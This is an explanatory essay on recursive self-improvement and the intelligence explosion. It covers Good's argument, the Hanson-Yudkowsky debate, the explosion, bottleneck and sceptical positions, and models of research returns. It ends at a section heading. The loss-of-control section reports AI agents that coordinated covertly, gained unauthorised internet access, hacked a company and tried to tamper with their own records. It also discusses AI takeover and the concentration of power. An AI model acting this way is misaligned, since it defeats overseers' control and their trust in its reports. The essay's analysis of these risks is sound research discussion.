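# Recursive self-improvement, the intelligence explosion, and whether safety planning is keeping pace

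## What recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones, with or without human involvement. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Improvement can also feed on itself for decades without causing an explosion, though writers often treat the two as the same thing. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers make better chips, and that loop has produced about sixty years of fast but fairly steady progress.

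For most of its history the subject belonged to speculation. It now figures in company plans. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The leading companies aim to automate AI research and development as a whole, meaning all the work of making a new model: ideas, code, experiments, training and testing. (Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those companies.)

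### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. The reasoning then runs:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
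3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Much of Good's argument depends on premises he left unstated. Step 2 treats machine design as one of the skills that come with general intelligence. This is true by Good's definition, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at design. But the definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, and in what order its skills would develop. A system might be superb at mathematics and mediocre at choosing which experiment to run next. Conversely, a system that was excellent at AI research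 and hopeless at much else could start the loop without being ultraintelligent.

Step 4 also depends on the design step repeating, with each machine better at AI research than its maker, an assumption that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies. But repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. For example, if a machine that scores 100 on some scale of ability builds one that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last, every machine is better than its maker but none ever passes 120. An explosion requires each gain to make the next one easier, or at least to improve the designer faster than the design problem gets harder. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall similarly argued in 2007 that if people can build an artificial intellect equal to their own, that intellect can build another equal, but it does not follow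 that either can improve itself without limit.

The last hidden premise is that nothing besides intelligence limits the process. Good considered this more carefully than the famous passage suggests. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined people educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it for a "far more economical and larger machine". A larger machine needs parts and power, however good its design. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably had none. An associate editor of the book added a note that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the point still holds. Chan and colleagues list several factors that work against an explosion today: diminishing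 returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs.

### From Turing to the 2008 debate

Good had predecessors. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces an early form of the idea to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann supposed that automata below some critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build more complex ones, and that the process "can become explosive". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing had in mind machines that extend their own abilities by learning. The specific idea of using a machine to design a better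 machine appears in a paper Good wrote in 1959.

Many people still picture the idea the way Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, described it in 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a single "seed" AI that its makers design to improve itself, and that then becomes superintelligent about as fast as is physically possible. Yudkowsky considered this "ultrarapid takeoff" both the most likely outcome and the most dangerous.

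In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI very quickly improving its own capabilities.) Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to privately develop a set of tools that improve one another until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, aiming to use better tools to make better tools. Hanson found it hard to imagine a more promising start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that bursts of mutual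 improvement usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Presumably he meant that a mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improved AI would be upgrading the thing that does the inventing. According to a summary of the post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he predicted from this that a process good at improving other processes should, once turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM", and is extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. So far the record doesn't fit this prediction neatly. AI systems now contribute a good deal to AI research, and progress has been neither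 flat nor instantaneous. A defender can reply that nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself, because people still do part of the work.

Much of the disagreement was about *where* an explosion might happen. In a later passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson argued mainly against the "local" scenario, in which one AI system and a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software and race ahead of everyone else. A reader can reject that scenario and still think that a whole industry, with its data centres and thousands of researchers, might accelerate sharply. Hanson's own prediction has held up no better than the seed AI scenario. He expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, as the essay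 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes. The researcher Paul Christiano restated and extended the case for gradual change in 2018.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it, which would take more than the ability to rewrite its own source code. A reader objected that this still pictured a mind as something written in code. The reader guessed that the working code of a real AI would be fairly small and already well optimised, and that the mind would grow out of it through learning, which is roughly what happened.

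### How a present-day model is made

A modern AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A comparatively short program sets these numbers during training, and nobody writes them by hand.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other human-made data, and the training program adjusts the weights after each error to improve later predictions slightly. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training then shapes it, partly with examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a check scores the attempts, and the program shifts the weights towards whatever succeeded. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*,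 a Google DeepMind study, that these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, however much the model is used.

The model works within a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it documents, lets it run programs or search the web, stores its notes and sometimes divides a job among many copies of it. A better scaffold can make the same model considerably more capable. More computation when the model is used can do the same, by letting it reason at length before it answers.

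Before training a full-size model, researchers test many ideas for improving it in smaller training runs and extrapolate the results to the full size. Most of the ideas fail. All of this work needs chips. "Compute" means the hardware and the calculations done on it, and experiments compete for it with full training runs and with the models already serving customers. A full training run can take three months or more.

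### Three things that share a name

Against this background, "an AI improving itself" can mean quite different things.

Recursive self-improvement can mean a program that edits its own code. Researchers have built systems that do this, and for a modern AI the code is usually the scaffold around the model. These edits can improve performance, but most of the system's ability comes from its weights, which the edits don't change, so they don't turn a weak model into a strong one.

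Recursive self-improvement can mean an AI that changes its own weights. A model has no obvious way to find and correct the mistaken values among its billions of weights, as a programmer might correct a line of code, but it can produce material to train on. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, by playing against itself and learning from the games. However, its design stayed fixed, and it became no better at building game-playing programs. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the word "recursive" for systems that get better at improving themselves, and by that standard AlphaZero's self-play does not qualify.

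Or it can mean AI systems doing a company's research on its next model: proposing ideas, writing the training code, running the experiments, generating the data. Here the system that does the improving and the system that benefits are different objects. Genewein and colleagues remark that the "self" in the phrase is purely structural and carries no philosophical weight. They also include gains from division of labour, where a group of AI agents specialises, frees up resources and puts them back into further improvement. (Their human comparison is Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity while also having to farm, hunt or gather.)

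The current argument is mostly about this kind of automated research. Unlike the seed AI of 2001, it needs a company's chips, money and permission, and it leaves traces in budgets and computer logs. It also comes in degrees. Forethought applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. By that definition it is already under way, since companies have for years used AI to tune training settings and to help lay out chips. An announcement that it "has begun" therefore conveys very little without details of how much of the work AI does and how much faster the work goes as a result.

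### Software loops and hardware loops

AI can improve through software (better algorithms, data, code and ways of organising research) or hardware (more and better chips). The software loop is faster because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. A better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, although AI may shorten the design stage.

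Better software can also substitute for more chips. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the computation, existing machines can do three times as much, including running three times as many AI researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate recent annual growth at roughly 1.5 times for computation per dollar, 2.5 times for spending on hardware and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. Together these multiply to about tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty on each. A software-driven intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that better algorithms, data and code could produce runaway progress on their own, with a roughly fixed stock of chips. It gets the most attention because it could happen fastest and would need no new construction that outsiders might notice.

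### Fizzle, speed-up or explosion

Suppose that AI has taken over all the research, and that the first doubling of its ability takes twelve months. If the next doubling takes twenty-four months and the one after that forty-eight, AI keeps improving but progress slows, because the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. If every doubling takes twelve months, progress continues at a constant rate, which is still very fast by the standards of most technologies. If the next doublings take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, ability would in theory become infinite at the end of the second year.

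Economists use a single number, the returns to research effort (*r*), to measure whether growing research labour outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. If it is 1, progress holds its pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice growth of this kind meets some limit and bends into an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where the bend lies for AI research. An intelligence explosion requires only that years of progress fit into months, which could happen before the curve flattens. Whether growth slows after a threefold gain or a thousandfold one therefore matters far more than the fact that it eventually slows.

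The loop could also stall because it needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. AlphaZero's wins showed whether it was improving, but general intelligence has no equivalent measure, especially above the human level, where people struggle to judge the answers. Another limit is generation time, the time it takes to get from one improved system to the next. If every generation includes a three-month training run, there can be at most four a year, however good the researchers are, and an explosion would have to come from very large gains per generation. Companies may get around this by improving one model repeatedly through post-training, or by finding ways to train faster. Chan and colleagues think both are plausible but do not know how far either can go.

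People who have thought hard about this still disagree widely, and they fall into roughly three camps. Those who hold the explosion view think an intelligence explosion is possible soon and that the world should prepare before it starts. Those who hold the bottleneck view think AI will speed up its own development, but that limits such as compute, experiments and tasks that are hard to automate will keep the acceleration modest. Those who hold the sceptical view think the idea is either confused, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can use to make itself more intelligent, or oversold, because it draws a very large conclusion from a few suggestive trends.

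## The case that an intelligence explosion is possible soon and the world is unready

The most prominent recent statement of the explosion view is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark. As a numbered argument, their case runs:

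1. AI systems are on track to do most of the work of AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.
2. Once they can do all of it, a single company will be able to run an automated research workforce far larger than its human one.
3. That workforce will build better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again, and this growth will outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
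4. Shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation and slow training runs will not halt the loop before it has compressed years of progress into months.
5. So an intelligence explosion could happen soon.
6. An explosion would be dangerous, because AI would advance faster than people can adapt to it, oversee it or keep its owners in check.
7. The protections against those dangers take years to build, and the world does not have enough of them.
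8. So governments should start preparing now, before anyone knows whether an explosion will happen.

Because step 5 says only "could", Chan and colleagues need premises 3 and 4 only to have a fair chance of being true. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion. To refute them, a critic would have to show that an explosion is too unlikely to be worth preparing for, not just that a shortage of compute might stop the loop. But even a small chance satisfies "could", and step 8 follows only if the chance is substantial or the preparations require few resources.

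Pachocki and Clark also work for companies that benefit when investors believe AI is about to become far more powerful. But in the paper they signed, they ask governments to supervise those companies, which is hard to explain as marketing.

### Why AI research might be automated early

Premise 1 rests partly on a recent trend. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues also give four reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work.

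AI research is almost entirely digital, so an AI system can write a training program, run it, read the results and change the program without any lab work. A biologist, by contrast, has to wait for cells to grow.

Another is that success is often easy to measure. This makes the work easier to check and easier to train models to do, since reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. In AI research, the score can be how fast a program runs or how many errors a model makes. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a test the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

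Choosing which problem to work on has no such score, and Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. So the argument from measurability explains why much of the research might be automated quickly, but it also gives a reason to expect the rest to lag. Favaro and Clark answer that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They add that even if AI never learns to choose good problems, people who spend their time choosing them can each direct far more work than before. This is a good argument that research will speed up, but a weaker one for full automation, which premise 2 requires.

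The third reason is competition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he also says that greatly accelerating the field may not be the right collective choice, especially in the short term. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but gives this a lower priority because self-improvement and automated safety research seem more urgent.

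Finally, AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and they understand the work. For example, Anthropic picked out 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then tested whether its models would have chosen a better next step. A law firm also has records of how its staff work, but it doesn't build the model that might learn from them.

### Counting the automated workforce

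Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce in premise 2 by counting tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens, or half a million, in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, then:

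10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researcher-equivalents. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, so it ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Today only thousands of people do this research at the leading companies.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 estimate that depends heavily on how a day's work is defined. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, started from about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is enough for 80 million workers if each "processes" tokens at the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. The estimate falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million if work is measured by the number of tokens a model needs for software tasks that take a person an hour. Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It stressed that this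 is not the number of human jobs AI could do today, since there are many tasks AI cannot do however much computation it uses.

The larger estimate by Chan and colleagues explicitly assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher will cost about as much to run as today's systems. The actual cost could easily be lower or higher. The price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But developers often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, which uses more tokens and so costs more.

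OpenAI's own spending suggests that the figure of "millions" of automated researchers depends heavily on running costs staying low. At the price Epoch AI used, $10 per million tokens of output, half a million tokens cost $5. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that the company's researchers were each using around $600 of tokens a day, and some more than $7,000. If an automated researcher needed $600 of output a day at Epoch AI's price, ten trillion tokens would support only about 170,000 of them. At $7,000 a day, they would support about 14,000, not much above the 10,000 or so people Epoch AI estimates work at the leading companies in any role. The comparison is crude because prices vary between models, part of the bill pays for text the model reads, and a person directing several AI agents may get much more than one day's work out of them.

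To gauge what so many researchers would achieve, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse. If AI companies had a tenth of their researchers, or if the researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but losing nine researchers out of ten could hurt a project much more than a tenfold increase would help it. Chan and colleagues themselves note that extra researchers duplicate one another's work and struggle to divide up some problems.

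The explosion view therefore relies on the AI workforce growing as well as starting large. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply it a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different figures. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. The number of AI workers at that level could therefore grow about 25 times a year, compared with less than 5% growth in human research effort.

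### Three dangers

An intelligence explosion would bring forward dangers that advanced AI might pose anyway, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and job losses, and would leave less time to deal with them. The problem is worst where AI can speed up the threat more than the defence. AI might help people design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues are less worried about computer security, where AI could speed up both attack and defence, although organisations would still need time to install the fixes.

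MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the strain on decision-making by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Human thought, elections and treaty negotiations don't speed up to match faster technology.

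Loss of control is the second danger. When people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and over time they lose the expertise to fix it. A misaligned system that helps to train its successor could also "poison" that successor's development. Chan and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI told about 1,200 AI agents inside the company to complete hacking tests separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own records. The hacking is not so surprising, given the task, but the agents also ignored the task's limits and tried to alter the evidence. This is more worrying because people overseeing automated research would depend on both the limits and the evidence. The incident was not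 an isolated case. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which outside evaluators would consider a model's actions problematic, though most caused no known harm in the real world.

The third danger, the erosion of checks on power, can arise even if AI is obedient. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful actor only while it cannot vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A state with a modest lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Within a country, a would-be ruler has always needed the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, who can refuse. Automating their work removes the need for their cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger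 to arrive before an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to seize power alone.

Solving the second problem could make the third worse. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to escape control, but it is also more useful to an owner who wants to be beyond anyone else's control.

Chan and colleagues treat these outcomes as uncertain. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. New technologies might still have to wait for experiments, materials and regulators. AI might also speed up safety research, and rivals might copy advances quickly enough to stop any one actor from pulling far ahead. Each of these would make step 6 less alarming but would not rule it out.

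### Why preparation would have to come first

A natural objection is that people should concentrate on aligning AI (making it pursue the aims its developers intend) and leave everything else for later. On this view, other preparations won't help if superintelligent AI is misaligned, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for more capable AI. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand, for example, if AI will soon do it much faster. But they argue that several important problems need attention sooner. Someone could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and would then control superintelligent AI when it arrived. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives also usually hold their posts for years, so the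 people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may well still be in charge when it ends.

Some opportunities also disappear once people know who is winning. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligent AI, and each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both have a reason to agree in advance that the winner will share, but that reason disappears for the winner once it has won. Similarly, AI researchers can now influence their employers by threatening to leave, but they will lose most of that influence when AI can do their jobs.

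Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, since legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. It might also be under way before outsiders noticed, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Pachocki writes that he is "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

This is a strong case for preparations that would be useful in many futures, such as better information about what is happening inside the companies. The case for detailed plans is weaker because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse admit, people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the main challenges of the next hundred years, however hard they tried.

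### From near-certain catastrophe to great abundance

People who accept most of this argument still disagree about what would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, now take the most pessimistic view. In their book, which AI Frontiers outlines in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what results, and so cannot choose the drives those systems acquire. Evolution favoured humans who ate energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. An AI that learned to earn human approval might likewise end up wanting something quite different from human wellbeing. It could destroy people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans'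 forests because they want the land.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could defeat humanity without an intelligence explosion. They think even an AI about as capable as a moderately gifted human genius could do it, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they answer the title question with "Probably". They compare AI progress to nuclear fission, where a small, smooth increase in the number of neutrons each reaction produces can turn a process that dies out into a chain reaction.

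They also don't think alignment is impossible. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they expect people could solve it with enough attempts, but fear there may be only one attempt with superintelligent AI. Others share the worry but are less confident. The reviewer in *Book Review* agrees with the book's thesis but would put "probably" before "dies". A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Chan and colleagues place human extinction at the extreme end of a range of possible outcomes.

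MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the assumption that everything depends on alignment. They describe much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, and they expect a century of ordinary technological progress alone to more than double average incomes. According to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they expect about a century of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even without a software feedback loop. A critic who refutes premises 3 and 4 would therefore still have to answer both the pessimists and the optimists.

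The disagreement extends to what people should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Pachocki wants developers to slow down when safety requires it, but thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an explosion earlier might make it gentler, because software improvements made now would leave less room for a sudden burst later.

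## The case for limited acceleration, and the case that the idea is confused

The explosion view has two groups of critics, who also disagree considerably with each other. Those who hold the bottleneck view dispute quantities, such as how much a chip shortage would slow research, so new evidence can change their minds. The second group, the sceptics, think the argument goes wrong earlier, either because of how it uses words like "intelligence" and "self" or because its defenders have given too little evidence.

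### Thinking is only part of the work

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, finance, law and cities all changed alongside them. Besiroglu had recently left Epoch AI with Ege Erdil, a leading defender of the bottleneck view, to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Both men expect AI to transform the economy through many industries at once rather than through one company's research department.

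Their argument about AI research has the same form. Progress needs both thinking and experiments, and a surplus of one can't make up indefinitely for a shortage of the other. Erdil compares this to an army with excellent leaders but only a hundred soldiers. If automation multiplied the thinking a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed the same, the AI researchers would soon have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The argument contradicts premise 4 of the explosion view, that such shortages will not halt the loop before it has compressed years of progress into months.

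Patel replied that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. When better software reduces the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can run more experiments, so self-improvement eases its own shortage of chips. But Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that most important software advances seem to work only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives as examples the Transformer and "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each input. An automated researcher with little compute could test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. That is a more serious obstacle than a shortage of chips, because reducing the compute that small experiments need doesn't remove it.

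The evidence that compute drives progress is mostly circumstantial. Besiroglu noted that AI algorithms began improving faster at about the time spending on compute rose sharply, and that most advances come from organisations with a lot of chips. Patel objected that OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute. Erdil answered that a badly run company can waste its chips. That is true, but it makes the argument compatible with either outcome, so neither is strong evidence for it. A proper test would increase either compute or labour enormously while holding the other fixed. Besiroglu admitted that this rarely happens and that companies haven't published what they know. Economists' estimates of how far labour can replace compute also conflict. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that models in which labour alone drives progress may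 overstate the case for an explosion.

Erdil also doubts premise 1, that AI will soon do most or all of the research. A researcher's job is messy and involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results, so he doesn't expect it to be much easier to automate than other computer work. In Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of a project instantaneous while the last tenth takes as long as before. The project then finishes ten times faster, and more intelligence can't speed it up further. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a year's progress into about five weeks, so the bottleneck view holds only if the part AI can't speed up is fairly large.

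Erdil's third objection is to premise 2, the vast automated workforce. He thinks people overestimate it because they picture AI doing narrow tasks like writing code. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at extended research of the kind OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. AI's advantage is smaller in work that human brains do well. In 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, about the same as the world's average output per person. But revenue measures only what customers paid, and competition could keep prices low no matter how useful the work was.

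Erdil called his arguments against a software explosion "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, he put the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10–20% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's figure is compatible with the explosion view, which concludes only that an explosion "could" happen soon. He told Patel in 2025 that he found a feedback loop including robots, factories and chips much more plausible than one made of software alone.

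Kokotajlo replied that current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, would disappear as research accelerated. This is circular if those weaknesses prevent the acceleration. Patel (2026) gives a better reply in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel had expected compute and data from human experts to be major bottlenecks, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. He then helped run a study of the public data used for pretraining between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, and AI could do that work entirely within a data centre.

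Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces runaway growth within six years. Erdil would dispute that automation will spread that fast. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates that the present self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

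AI has since passed some of the limits Erdil mentioned in 2025. He recalled that the methods behind AlphaZero had failed to produce competent mathematicians, and suggested that attempts to turn language models into agents might disappoint in the same way. In 2026 AI systems solved Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and AI agents did a substantial part of the research at leading companies. Erdil also thought in 2025 that AI was very far from being able to play an unfamiliar video game, but he now expects it to beat any game on the online shop Steam by some time in 2027. His central claim about experiments has not had a comparable test, because no company has yet automated the thinking in research so that only the experiments remain.

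### Work that has to wait its turn

Unlimited chips would not remove every delay, since some steps can't start until others finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds this constraint to the economics of research. Two teams that write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work. The standard models allow for some duplication but still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they would have to design, install and test one round of changes before starting the next.

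He therefore adds a quantity he calls "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people or AI agents split up a project, coordinate and combine their results, such as software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the ability to use it in parallel. If this ability grows as fast as the automated workforce, an explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it grows more slowly but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens less quickly. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

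The argument challenges the usual evidence for premise 3, that the growth of the workforce will outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas. This evidence comes from past research, when researchers were generally scarcer than ways to use them, so it provides little information about what happens when there are millions of them. In AI research, a training run consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but they don't shorten that sequence. A company can't skip the sequence by trying every possible model, either. Just storing every version of a ten-trillion-parameter model, even with one bit per parameter, would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

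Trammell gives much of the best reply himself. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching to automated researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Each copy can also become more intelligent, which speeds up research without adding researchers. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and offers his model mainly as a reason to distrust forecasts of its timing. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing at what size additional agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

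*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works out what a fixed delay does to the mathematics. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *D* the time between finding an improvement and putting it to work in research:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*(*t*)^(1−β) · (*k* · *A*(*t*−*D*))^λ

λ measures how strongly progress responds to research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, *c* and *k* are constants, and the returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β. With no delay and *r* above 1, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time. Any delay rules out this literal singularity, because the AI systems now at work reflect an earlier, finite level of technology. But growth is still extremely fast, and an intelligence explosion remains possible, because the exponent of *A* is multiplied by *r* in every period of length *D*. Leaving the constants aside, if *r* is 1.5 and *A* starts at 10, it reaches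 about 32 after one delay, 178 after two and 2,400 after three. If each delay lasted three months, *A* would grow more than two-hundredfold in nine months.

### Whether intelligence belongs to a brain

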